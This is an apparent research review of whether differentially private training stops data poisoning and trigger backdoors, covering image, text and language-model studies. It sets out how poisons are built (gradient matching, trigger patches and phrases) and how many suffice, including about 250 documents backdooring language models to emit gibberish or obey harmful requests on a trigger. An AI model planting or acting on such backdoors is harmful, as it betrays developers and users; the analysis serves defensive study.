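Hong and colleagues define the success rate as a share of 100 targets, but 9.33 percent of 100 isn't a whole number, and where they print the counts, the totals are 73 and 78. Presumably they left out targets that the network already got wrong or for which the attacker could not make a usable poison. So 46.58 percent is 34 of 73 targets, and 9.33 percent is probably 7 of 75. The gap between those two rates is too large to be chance, but the gap between 9.33 percent and the 8.97 percent they got with a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01 could easily be.

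The exception account predicts roughly this result. The noise cannot have protected the Purchase-100 model, though. Fifty passes in batches of 100 take 5,000 steps. With a noise multiplier of 0.01, the earlier estimate, $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, implies that a poison that always pushed at full length would reach about 70 times the accumulated noise.

### Several poisons

Hong and colleagues then let the attacker combine poisons against the same target, on Purchase-100 only. With clipping alone, the attack succeeded on at least 94.67 percent of targets at every clipping norm they tried. But tightening the norm from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons in a successful attack from 1.08 to 5.43, at a RAD of only 0.011. Norms below 0.1 gave the defender no further benefit.

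An 80-fold tighter clipping norm therefore raised the number of poisons needed only five-fold. One likely reason is that clipping shortens clean gradients too. While the norm is between the lengths of typical clean and poisoned gradients, tightening it reduces the poison's advantage. Once the norm is shorter than nearly every gradient, tightening it further shrinks them all by the same factor, much like lowering the learning rate, so the balance between poisoned and clean data doesn't change.

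According to Hong and colleagues, several poisons overcome clipping because each batch then contains more than one of them. This can't be the full explanation, because five poisons among 10,000 records, in batches of 100, land in about five different batches on each pass. Their effects on the parameters more likely add up across training steps, which works just as well for the attacker.

Noise could stop the combined attack, but only with a large loss of accuracy. In the logistic regression, a noise multiplier of 0.4 cut success to 7.14 percent and raised the average number of poisons to 27.5, with a relative accuracy drop (RAD) of 0.748. In a fully connected network on the same data, a noise multiplier of 1 brought success to zero with a RAD of 0.612. Hong and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to DP-SGD adding the same amount of noise throughout training while gradients shrink as the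 model learns. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass, but acknowledge that this would give up the privacy guarantee.

The attack falls between an exception and a rule. Five poisons are far too few for the model to learn anything about customers in general. But they all resemble the same target in the model's features, so each one reinforces the others.

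### Protecting only half of the training

Hong and colleagues also tested transfer learning with clipping and noise in only the original training or only the later retraining. They again used the logistic regression on Purchase-100, a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01.

| First stage (clean data) | Second stage (poisons added) | Success, one poison | Success, several poisons | Average poisons needed |
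|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 34 of 73 | 73 of 73 | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | Clipping and noise | 13 of 73 | 45 of 73 | 2.47 |
| Clipping and noise | Ordinary | 13 of 78 | 78 of 78 | 3.47 |

The last row is unexpected. The poison arrives only in the second stage, when nothing limits its gradient, and differential privacy in the first stage gives no guarantee about later examples. Yet one poison succeeded on 17 percent of targets instead of 47, about as rarely as when the defence covered the poisoned stage. Using the defence in both stages, at the same settings, gave the 8.97 percent mentioned above.

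To explain this, Hong and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points. The network trained with DP-SGD learned a more complicated boundary between the groups and was more confident about points close to it, so a poison would have to move the parameters further to change a prediction. They call this overfitting, which is surprising because DP-SGD limits how closely a model can fit individual examples. A plot of 700 points in two dimensions is weak evidence for why a model trained on shopping records resists poisoning. The result they were trying to explain matters more, because it means that attack success can fall under DP-SGD for reasons other than a limit on the poison's influence.

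### Thousands of copies of one picture

Poisoning without a trigger can be indiscriminate as well as targeted. Hong and colleagues also tried two indiscriminate attacks on a linear model that separates dresses from coats in 10,800 FashionMNIST pictures. The attacker could add poisons equal to as much as 40 percent of the clean data.

The first attack flipped labels at random. At the 40 percent level, the ordinary model had a RAD of 0.028, and a clipping norm of 4 reduced this to 0.011. Adding noise gave no further benefit.

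The second, an attack that Steinhardt and colleagues had published in 2017, did far more damage, with a RAD of 0.178 at the same level. Clipping did not help, and at a norm of 2 the RAD rose to 0.217. Hong and colleagues found that the 4,320 poisons were 3,970 copies of a single coat picture and 350 copies of two dress pictures. The model fitted these first and then adjusted its boundary slightly for the clean pictures. During training its accuracy was above 90 percent on the poisons and below 80 percent on the clean pictures. With random label flipping, its accuracy was under 30 percent on the poisons and over 80 percent on the clean pictures.

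Clipping fails here because it limits each copy separately. All 3,970 copies have the same gradient at any given step, so their clipped gradients can add up to 3,970 times the clipping norm. The clean pictures vary, so their gradients partly cancel. Clipping may even make things worse by shortening the long gradients of clean pictures the model misclassifies, which would otherwise pull the decision boundary back.

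This attack is a real example of repetition without variety, like the identical spaniels imagined earlier. A poison that survives clipping may therefore be an exception that the attacker has planted thousands of times, rather than a rule. Hong and colleagues reasonably call the attack unrealistic, since a developer who deleted exact duplicates would remove nearly all of it.

Private training also fails to stop subtler indiscriminate poisons. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) tested DP-SGD against training pictures with small alterations designed to make the trained network inaccurate. DP-SGD was among the defences that failed to restore accuracy, and some of those defences left the network less accurate than it was with no defence.

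### Poisons built to push in one direction

The frog-and-aeroplane attack works best on a network that is already mostly trained. When a network is trained from scratch, its features keep changing, and a poison that is close to the target in one network's features may be far from it in another's. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using gradients instead of features.

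The attacker would ideally add the target picture itself with the wrong label, because training on it would then teach the network exactly the wrong answer. A person checking the labels would catch that. So the attacker takes ordinary, correctly labelled pictures from the class the target should end up in and alters them slightly until their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled target. Write $g_t$ for the gradient that the target would produce with the attacker's label, and $g_i$ for the gradient of poison $i$ with its own correct label. The attacker minimizes

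$$1 - \frac{\left\langle g_t, \sum_i g_i \right\rangle}{\|g_t\| \, \left\|\sum_i g_i\right\|},$$

which is 0 when the two directions coincide and 1 when they are at right angles. Only direction counts, not length. The attacker computes the gradients on a clean network of their own, adjusts the pixels over 250 steps, repeats this from eight random starting points and keeps the best set.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time against a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. It used 500 poisons (1 percent of the data) and changed no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. The feature-based method of Shafahi and colleagues succeeded 1.25 percent of the time in the same setting. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92 percent either way.

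These are the aligned poisons described as a risk in the arithmetic on group privacy, since the attacker chooses them so that their gradients add up. Geiping and colleagues could push the success rate below 15 percent with gradient noise, but the network's clean accuracy fell by over 20 percent. An attacker who knew the noise level could regain much of the lost success rate by applying the same clipping and fresh random noise while making the poisons. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) reports a success rate of 86.25 percent against DP-SGD with a noise level of 0.01.

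However, both groups used the name DP-SGD for a looser method. They clipped the averaged gradient of the whole batch once, whereas private training requires clipping each example's gradient before averaging. Borgnia and colleagues explain that their network uses batch normalization, which rescales each picture using statistics from the rest of its batch, so one picture's gradient can't be separated from those of the others. Geiping and colleagues justify varying only the noise by citing Hong and colleagues' finding that noise is what matters. That finding holds for attacks with several poisons, but against a single poison, clipping each example's gradient had provided most of the protection, and neither test included it.

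It is hard to say whether the missing step would have changed the outcome. Five poisons were enough to get past it on Purchase-100, and gradient matching uses hundreds, which is a reason to doubt that it would have helped. But the two cases involve very different attacks, datasets and models.

The same groups found defences that reduce accuracy less than DP-SGD does. In Borgnia and colleagues' tests, mixing four training pictures and their labels into one (mixup) cut the success rate of gradient matching to 5 percent, though an attacker who anticipated the mixing succeeded 55 percent of the time. Adding random noise to the training pictures and training on the worst of several altered versions of each stopped even an attacker who had prepared for the defence. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) generate poisons during training and teach the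 network to resist them. They report a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy than DP-SGD gives.

More recent work casts some doubt on how precisely anyone has measured these attacks. *Witches' Brew* used ten target pictures per experiment, with eight networks for each. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) ran 900 gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10, pairing each of 100 aeroplane pictures with each of the other nine classes as the attacker's label. The average success rate was 78.94 percent, but 58.67 percent of the cases succeeded every time and 17.44 percent succeeded less than 40 percent of the time. With only ten targets, the choice of pictures can shift the average a good deal, which may explain a modest difference between two defences. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reported only 35 percent success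 for the same attack, over 100 tests with 1.1 percent of the data poisoned. Neither 2025 study tried private training, and nobody appears to have published a test of gradient matching against DP-SGD with proper per-example clipping.

### Few poisons do the work

Most of the poisons in a 500-picture attack may have no effect, which leaves fewer to teach the network a rule. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, looked for the smallest subset that makes an attack succeed on its own and whose removal makes it fail. For gradient matching against a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, only about 8 percent of 500 poisons were effective in this sense, or some 40 pictures. The share was around 90 percent for a different attack, built for victims that retrain only the last layer of an existing network. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much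 of the network the attack has to influence. Small pixel changes can fairly easily steer a picture's gradient in the last layer, but they can make only a few pictures match a gradient across the whole network.

As training went on, the effective poisons' gradients also moved away from those of their own class and closer to the target's, while becoming very unlike one another. The ineffective poisons stayed together in larger clusters. In a space with millions of dimensions, gradients can easily approach the same target and still be unlike each other. For example, if each poison's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target's (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle) and is otherwise unrelated to the other poisons' gradients, any two poisons' gradients have a similarity of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

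This matters for private training because DP-SGD clips the whole gradient, including the part unrelated to the target. At a similarity of 0.3, a clipped poison pushes towards the target with less than a third of the permitted length, so 40 poisons count for about 12 perfectly aligned ones. In the earlier example, with a noise multiplier of 1, their combined push would be roughly 8 times the accumulated noise instead of 28, before accounting for any opposing push from clean pictures. The 0.3 is only illustrative because Yang and colleagues did not test private training. If their account is right, though, gradient matching is much closer to a few dozen exceptions that partly reinforce each other than to a rule supported by 500 examples.

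Yang and colleagues' own defence fits that reading. At intervals during training, it picks out the most central examples of each class in gradient space, assigns every other example to the nearest of these, and drops any central example that has no others assigned to it. They report that this sharply reduces the success of gradient matching and other targeted attacks, with a slight loss of accuracy. Dropping the examples with the highest loss did not work, because it mostly removed clean pictures. The effective poisons were not the hardest examples to fit, so a defender can't count on them having unusually long gradients for clipping to shorten, as the single poisons of Hong and colleagues did.

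## Does private training stop trigger backdoors?

A trigger is a feature that all the poisoned examples share and that pulls them towards the same label. Gradient matching has to create that shared pull image by image. Because aligned gradients add up, limiting each example's influence should stop a backdoor that relies on one triggered example but be less effective against one that relies on thousands. Published tests cover that whole range, but they rarely use the same units. Some give the share of the whole dataset that carries the trigger and others the share of one class, so "50 percent" in one paper can be the same dose as "5 percent" in another. Private training limits each example separately, so the useful figure is the number of triggered examples, together with the size of the dataset.

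### One to eight poisons

In their 2020 paper, *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea poisoned privately trained models to find out how private DP-SGD really is. The proven epsilon is only an upper bound, so the true value could be much smaller. Their procedure uses poisoned examples to find a lower bound. If a few of these examples change the trained model more than a given epsilon allows, the true epsilon must be larger.

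The auditor takes a clean training set and makes a second one by replacing $k$ examples with poisons. The auditor then trains 500 models on each, and applies a test that tries to tell from a finished model which set it came from. Suppose the test answers "poisoned" for a share $p_1$ of the poisoned models and a share $p_0$ of the clean ones. Group privacy requires $p_1 \le e^{k\epsilon} p_0$ (ignoring delta), so

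$$\epsilon \ge \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

Jagielski and colleagues used cautious estimates of both shares, so that each lower bound holds with 99 percent confidence. With 500 models on each side, even a test that is always right can't give a lower bound above 4.54 on epsilon.

The experiments used 1, 2, 4 or 8 poisoned examples. The training sets held 6,000 FashionMNIST images (T-shirts and trousers only), 10,000 CIFAR-10 images (aeroplanes and cars) or 10,000 shopping records, so eight poisoned examples made up 0.13 percent of the FashionMNIST set and 0.08 percent of each of the other two.

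They first tested an ordinary trigger, a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of an image. On FashionMNIST, they never measured an epsilon above 0.11 with it, even when they clipped gradients but added no noise, which gives no privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10, where they retrained only the last part of an existing network, they detected nothing. They attributed this to the large number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a pretrained model.

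Their explanation for the weakness on FashionMNIST starts from logistic regression, where the gradient of a poison $x_p$ with label $y_p$ is

$$\ell'(w \cdot x_p + b,\, y_p)\; x_p .$$

The first factor grows with the model's error on the poison, and the second is the picture itself. An ordinary backdoor works through the first factor. A T-shirt labelled "trousers" produces a large error, and an attacker who doubles that error needs half as many poisons. Clipping removes this advantage because it caps every gradient at the same length. The poison's gradient still points in the direction of the picture, which is mostly T-shirt with a small white square, so much of its permitted length probably goes into directions in which thousands of clean pictures already move the model.

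Jagielski and colleagues designed a poison for these conditions. They used singular value decomposition to find the direction along which the examples in a dataset vary least. They scaled a pattern in that direction to the length of a typical example, gave it the label with the lowest predicted probability, and inserted $k$ identical copies. Suppose clean data moves the model back and forth by about 10 units along one direction and by about 0.1 along another. A push of 1 unit would be much easier to detect along the second direction. The noise in DP-SGD is equally strong in every direction, so this advantage should shrink as the noise grows.

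On FashionMNIST the new poison gave lower bounds that were on average 3.84 times those of the white square. For the two-layer network, the best results over three clipping norms were:

| Proven epsilon | Measured lower bound, same starting parameters every run | Measured lower bound, random starting parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
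| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| None (clipping only) | 4.54 | 0.79 |

When every run started from the same parameters, the best measurements came within a factor of about four to seven of the proven limit. Random starting parameters hid much of the effect, although the privacy proofs don't count this randomness as protection. Accuracy on the training data was 96 to 98 percent throughout, so a developer couldn't have used it to tell the leaky settings from the safer ones.

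In 2020, the gap between measured and proven epsilon could have meant that the proofs were loose. That explanation is less likely in 2026 because the accounting of Saxena and colleagues is tight in the black-box sense. A measured epsilon well below a limit calculated that way suggests a weak attack, or data and networks that are less vulnerable than the worst case.

An effect that an auditor can detect may be far too small to serve as a backdoor. If the 0.15 in the first row came from eight poisons, the test must have flagged poisoned models at least $e^{8 \times 0.15} \approx 3.3$ times as often as clean ones, for instance 33 percent of the time against 10 percent. But the test flags a model when its score for the poison pattern, measured against its score for a blank input, passes a threshold that the auditor picked to separate the two groups. A model can pass that threshold and still give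 the pattern its old label. The audit also uses the same pattern in training and testing, so it does not show whether the poison affects any new picture. And an auditor can average over a thousand models, whereas an attacker usually has to succeed against the one that the developer trains.

### From 25 to 500 triggered texts

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, used larger doses and measured ordinary attack success. They put the words "differential privacy" in front of some training texts and gave those texts the attacker's label. They poisoned 100 of 25,000 film reviews from IMDb (0.4 percent), 25 of 5,452 questions from TREC (0.46 percent) and 500 of 560,000 encyclopedia descriptions from DBPedia (0.09 percent). They trained three models on each dataset: a simple model that averages word representations, a convolutional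 network, and BERT, a pretrained language model with about 109 million parameters. They subtracted from each attack success rate the share of the same texts that got the attacker's label without the trigger.

In six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, some setting of private training brought the attack's success rate below 5 percent while lowering accuracy by less than 5 percent. The drop was sometimes abrupt. For the convolutional network on DBPedia, the success rate was 98.8 percent with a clipping norm of 0.0001 and 0.2 percent with 0.00001, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 98.5 percent. (The paper's main text places a similar drop at 0.0001, but its full results place it at 0.00001.) For BERT on IMDb, the drop was more gradual. The success rate fell from 90.7 percent with a clipping norm of 1 to 50.1 percent at 0.0001 and zero at 0.00001, while accuracy fell from 88.2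 to 84.8 percent.

TREC was the hardest dataset to defend, even though it had only 25 poisoned examples. With a clipping norm of one millionth, the backdoor in BERT succeeded 95 percent of the time. Reducing the norm to one ten-millionth lowered the success rate to 16 percent, but accuracy fell to 62 percent. Adding noise without a tight clipping norm did no better. The attack succeeded 72.8 percent of the time at a noise multiplier of 0.5. It failed completely at a multiplier of 1, but the model's accuracy was 40.4 percent.

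TREC was not the easiest dataset, as it should have been if only the number of poisons mattered. The earlier estimate of signal to noise, $kq\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, also depends on how often training uses each example, and small datasets get more passes. Xu and colleagues trained BERT in batches of 32 and report how many passes it needed when they clipped at one millionth. From their figures, $kq\sqrt{T}$ is about 10 for IMDb, 11 for TREC and 13 for DBPedia. By this measure the three doses were nearly equal, so something other than the dose made TREC harder.

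Xu and colleagues suggest that the trigger is more prominent in TREC because its questions average 11 words, while IMDb reviews average 292. I would add that a dataset of 5,452 questions in six classes has few examples of any legitimate pattern, so a cap tight enough to suppress 25 examples with a shared phrase will also suppress a lot of ordinary learning.

Xu and colleagues also tried a stronger trigger, a three-word string they found by searching for one that already misled a model trained on clean data. The search returned "unfunny, unfunny, unfunny" for the averaging model on IMDb and a string of unrelated tokens for the convolutional network on DBPedia. Against that network, the clipping norm of 0.00001 that had stopped the plain phrase left the stronger trigger with a 98.6 percent success rate, and they had to clip a hundred times tighter to remove it. Some of this success may not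 be due to the poisons, because the success rate subtracts the result for the same texts without the trigger but not the trigger's effect on a model that never saw any poison.

When BERT was trained with both clipping and noise, the attack still succeeded 33.9 percent of the time on IMDb, 44.5 percent on DBPedia and 30.8 percent on TREC. This was a large improvement over using either one alone at the same setting, but some tighter clipping norms without added noise did better on IMDb and DBPedia. The paper reports no epsilon for any of these models. On IMDb the noise multiplier was 0.005, and if training took eight passes, a single example whose gradient was always at the clipping norm and in the same direction could outweigh the accumulated noise about 20 times over. These experiments can't show that a privacy guarantee protected BERT, because there was no meaningful guarantee.

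### 500 to 2,500 triggered pictures

In 2023, Fereshteh Razmi, Jian Lou and Li Xiong set out to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They published the final version of their paper, *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, in 2024. They did use proper private training with a stated epsilon. In their main test, they froze a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained only a new classifier on CIFAR-10. The attacker picked one class at random as the base and another as the target, put a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of some base-class pictures, and labeled them as the target class. Razmi and colleagues measured attack success only on base-class test pictures.

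CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each class, so Razmi and colleagues' percentages of the base class convert like this:

| Share of base class with the patch | Triggered pictures | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 1% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 5% |

Most of the experiments used 2,500 triggered pictures. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98.1 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 91.24 percent. With DP-SGD at an epsilon of 1, the attack essentially never succeeded when there were 500 or fewer triggered pictures, but accuracy fell by about 10 percent. Above 500, the attack's success rate rose with the number of triggered pictures, while accuracy hardly changed. Against 500 triggered pictures, the weakest DP-SGD privacy setting that kept the success rate at or below 1 percent was an epsilon of 2. Accuracy at that setting was 88.67 percent, less than 3 points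 below ordinary training.

At a fixed epsilon, the attack succeeds more often as the dose rises, as one would expect if the network learns the backdoor as a rule. But comparing 98.1 percent with zero is not quite fair, because the 98.1 percent comes from the attack with 2,500 pictures. An attack with fewer pictures would presumably do somewhat worse against an undefended network too, so the smaller dose may explain some of the fall.

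Razmi and colleagues say that the result is compatible with the theorem of Ma and colleagues. This is true only because the group bound, already vacuous at seven poisons in the earlier example, rules out almost nothing at 500. In that example, the bound guarantees something about 500 poisons only if epsilon is below about 0.014, so it can't explain why a defence works at epsilon 1 or 2.

Noise alone doesn't obviously explain it either. At epsilon 1 and a delta of 0.00001, one example can push the network by roughly a quarter of the accumulated noise, so 500 perfectly aligned examples could push it by more than 100 times the noise. Real triggered pictures must fall far short of that, partly because at least 4,500 unaltered pictures of the same class push the network the other way. The network's frozen layers may also respond only weakly to a small patch, since they weren't trained to detect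 it. That would fit the white square's failure in the CIFAR-10 audits, which also used frozen features.

Razmi and colleagues also tested label differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that hides only each example's label and treats the picture as public. It seems well suited to backdoors that depend on false labels. One method, ALIBI, adds noise to the labels and then corrects them statistically during training. Against 500 triggered pictures it kept success at or below 1 percent with an accuracy of 89.53 percent, slightly better than DP-SGD, and took 59 seconds to train instead of 140. Another, LP-2ST, randomly swaps labels among the classes that a first round of training found plausible. With 2,500 triggered pictures it was among the better methods, and at epsilon 1 it still let 39 percent of attacks through with an accuracy of 78 percent. (An epsilon for labels and an epsilon for whole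 examples promise different things, so equal values don't mean equal protection.)

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, got nearly the opposite result at the same dose. They were studying adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately distorted pictures, and compared it with several other defences, including DP-SGD. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch with a noise multiplier of 0.1, replacing its batch normalization with a version that doesn't mix examples, as private training requires. They poisoned 500 pictures (1 percent) for small-patch triggers and 2,500 (5 percent) for triggers that alter the whole picture.

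| Trigger | Triggered pictures | Success without defence | Success with DP-SGD | Clean accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 checkerboard | 500 | 100% | 99.90% | 71.40% |
| 2×2 checkerboard | 500 | 100% | 99.69% | 71.70% |
| 2×2 random pattern | 500 | 98.54% | 4.13% | 71.14% |
| Four corner patches, labels left correct | 500 | 88.64% | 99.40% | 71.24% |
| Faint Hello Kitty over the picture | 2,500 | 98.47% | 67.93% | 70.41% |
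| Faint random pattern over the picture | 2,500 | 100% | 99.92% | 70.06% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 2,500 | 95.04% | 57.60% | 69.22% |

With DP-SGD, the attack still succeeded 75.51 percent of the time on average, and accuracy was 70.74 percent instead of 94.41 percent. DP-SGD made things worse against the four corner patches. Gao and colleagues report that their own method reduced average attack success to 2.44 percent and kept accuracy at 81.60 percent.

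The two 2×2 patterns differ only in their pixels, but one backdoor remained almost fully effective while the other stopped working. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Gao and colleagues poisoned 250 pictures with each patch trigger. The 3×3 checkerboard still succeeded 99.87 percent of the time, but the 2×2 checkerboard now succeeded only 4.28 percent of the time. The network seems to learn a trigger either completely or not at all, depending on the pattern, the number of poisoned pictures, and perhaps chance, if each figure comes from a single run. An average over such results therefore describes almost none of the individual attacks.

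### Finding the poisons instead of outlasting them

Private training could also help a developer who never intends to deploy the private model. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, treat poisons as outliers. Ordinary training fits outliers along with everything else, which makes them hard to spot. A private model should fit them badly, so a developer can discard the training examples with the highest loss. The private model's accuracy then matters much less, because the developer can train an ordinary network on the remaining examples.

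Their most detailed test used no triggers. They mixed pictures of letters into a set of handwritten digits, for a total of 60,000 pictures. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, on this mixture and measured how well its reconstruction error separated letters from digits, on a scale where 100 means perfect separation.

| Letters among 60,000 pictures | Ordinary training | Best private setting | Noise multiplier at that setting |
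|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (0.1%) | 99.92 | 100 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 300 (0.5%) | 92.12 | 98.51 | 5 |
| 3,000 (5%) | 84.33 | 96.78 | 5 |
| 6,000 (10%) | 72.16 | 97.07 | 10 |

With 60 letters, private training was hardly needed. With more letters, ordinary training learned to reconstruct them too, and the best noise level rose. Du and colleagues point out that 300 letters put about one in every batch of 200, which they think is enough for the ordinary network to learn them. The noise can't be raised indefinitely, because at a noise multiplier of 50 the network no longer learned the digits properly.

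Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap between a private model's loss on outliers and its loss on ordinary data. The bound shrinks as $e^{c\epsilon}$ grows, where $c$ is the number of outliers, so more outliers call for a smaller epsilon. The table shows the same trend, but the theorem gives no usable numbers, because with 60,000 examples another term makes the bound vacuous unless epsilon is below about 0.0015 (at 95 percent confidence).

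In a smaller proof-of-concept experiment, they planted a trigger backdoor in the handwritten digits and report that private training improved detection of the poisoned examples. The method suits poisons with false labels, because a model that hasn't learned the trigger will predict a different label and so have a high loss on them. It would be a poor fit for Gao and colleagues' corner patches, where every poisoned picture has its correct label. It also fails once there are enough triggered examples for the private model to learn them, because their loss then drops like that of the other examples.

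### Why the tests disagree

Razmi and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD resists backdoors well, contrary to some earlier claims, and attribute the conflicting results to differences in noise, clipping and training settings. Comparing several of the tests partly supports their account.

| Test | Triggered examples | Noise | Attack success | Clean accuracy (ordinary training in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
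| Razmi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 500 of 50,000 | Epsilon 2 | At most 1% | 88.7% (91.2%) |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 3×3 checkerboard | 500 of 50,000 | Multiplier 0.1 | 99.9% | 71.4% (94.7%) |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 2×2 random pattern | 500 of 50,000 | Multiplier 0.1 | 4.1% | 71.1% (94.7%) |
| Xu and colleagues, BERT on IMDb | 100 of 25,000 | Multiplier 0.005 | 33.9% | 86.8% (88.2%) |
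| Xu and colleagues, BERT on TREC | 25 of 5,452 | Multiplier 0.1 | 30.8% | 87.4% (95.8%) |

The first two rows have the same number of triggered examples on the same dataset, so that number can't explain why their results differ. The noise is very different, though. At settings like those of Razmi and colleagues, an epsilon of 2 requires a noise multiplier above 1, more than ten times what Gao and colleagues used. With 100 passes and batches of 128 (a common size, assumed here), one example's influence on Gao and colleagues' network could be about five times the accumulated noise. That is too little noise to stop the network from memorizing a single mislabelled picture, let alone 500 triggered ones. Gao and colleagues mostly tested clipping, so their result is weak evidence about training with a meaningful privacy guarantee.

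The second difference is that Razmi and colleagues trained only the last layers of a network that could already recognize objects, so the earlier layers could not learn to detect the patch. Gao and colleagues trained every layer on poisoned data. Pretraining also explains why the first row lost so little accuracy despite much more noise. The frozen layers contain most of what the network needs to tell frogs from lorries, and training adds no noise to them.

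Clean accuracy also affects how to interpret the attack rates. A network that classifies 71 percent of clean pictures correctly and 99.9 percent of triggered ones as the attacker wants has learned the trigger far better than it has learned animals and vehicles. This is evidence against the idea that private training selectively removes backdoors, and it would make sense if a checkerboard in a fixed place is much easier to learn than a cat. BERT trained on TREC with a noise multiplier of 1 had an attack rate of zero, but the classifier had stopped working. In neither case did private training block the backdoor while preserving ordinary learning, which is what a defender would want.

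Small differences in the attack probably matter too. In Razmi and colleagues' version, the patch changes the label only for pictures of one class, so the network has to learn the patch and the class together. If an attacker relabels triggered pictures from many classes, the task is simpler because the patch alone determines the answer. The two CIFAR-10 experiments differ in all of these factors at once, so we can't tell from them how much each one contributes. The cleanest test would be to repeat Razmi and colleagues' series of doses, at the same epsilon, on a network with no frozen layers.

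### 250 documents in a language model

All of these models are small, and the datasets have at most 560,000 examples. Large language models train on billions of words from the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of an attack on these models depends on the number of poisoned documents. Until recently, researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text.

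They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read), so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They repeated each setting with three random seeds, for 72 models in total. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250.

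Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035 percent for the smallest. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference to the attack. Souly and colleagues found the same when they directly varied the poisoning rate for a backdoor that makes an existing model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. In the German experiment, a similar-looking phrase did not set off the backdoor, so the model had learned a narrow rule.

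The group privacy guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples, $k$, so percentages like these can make an attack look negligible when it isn't. The limit on the attacker's success grows with $e^{k\epsilon}$, regardless of the size of the dataset. At the same epsilon, training on 12 billion tokens or 260 billion gives the same guarantee against 250 poisoned documents (counting each document as one example), and that guarantee is vacuous at any epsilon in common use. For a behaviour that a clean model would show by accident one time in a thousand, epsilon would have to be below about 0.028 to rule anything out.

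If the developer fixes the noise and the batch size instead of epsilon, more data does help, because each document enters a smaller share of the batches. The ratio between one document's total contribution and the accumulated noise is $\sqrt{EB/N}/\sigma$ for $E$ passes over $N$ documents in batches of $B$, so it falls to roughly a fifth with about 22 times as many documents. The number of poisons an attacker needs might then grow with the square root of the dataset size instead of staying constant. This is only an extrapolation from the formula, and it ignores the larger batches that developers tend to use for larger models.

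Souly and colleagues trained these models without clipping each document's gradient or adding privacy noise, so their result with 250 documents is not direct evidence about private training. Xu and colleagues' BERT classifiers offer only a rough comparison, since they are much smaller, classify text instead of generating it, and were trained with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. A useful experiment would be to train one of Souly and colleagues' smaller models, with 600 million parameters, using DP-SGD at a stated epsilon, and raise the number of poisoned documents from 100 until the backdoor appeared.

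## Is it the clipping, the noise or the privacy guarantee that protects?

DP-SGD uses clipping and noise, and the privacy guarantee is a theorem about their combined effect. In several tests so far, the noise was too weak for the theorem to give a useful limit, yet some of the attacks failed, so something other than the guarantee must have stopped them. The prediction that exceptions fail and rules survive depends on a limit on each example's influence. An attack can also fail because the whole training run went badly, so its failure alone does not show that the model memorized the poison.

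### How long a poison's gradient is

Hong and colleagues got the idea of gradient shaping from measurements they made during poisoned training runs. They retrained a small network that had already learned FashionMNIST, using two kinds of poison. For the first, they blended coat pictures into 100 dress pictures and kept the label "dress". For the second, they put a white square in the corner of 1 percent of the training pictures and labelled them all "coat". On each pass through the data, they compared the average gradient of the poisons with the average clean gradient.

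With the blended pictures, the poisoned gradients were larger than the clean ones throughout training and pointed against them (a cosine similarity below zero). With the triggered pictures, the gap in size was similar at first but faded. By the end of 20 passes, the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient size was close to zero, which means that the network made almost no error on the triggered pictures. The cosine similarity was also close to zero, which means that learning them no longer worked against learning the clean ones.

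The fading suggests that the network had learned to fit both sets of pictures. A picture that is mostly coat but has the label "dress" conflicts with thousands of real coats. No clean picture has a white square, so the network can learn a rule about the square without changing how it classifies other pictures. Clipping then has little effect, since the triggered gradients are long only at the start. On this reading, clipping delays the learning of a trigger more than it prevents it.

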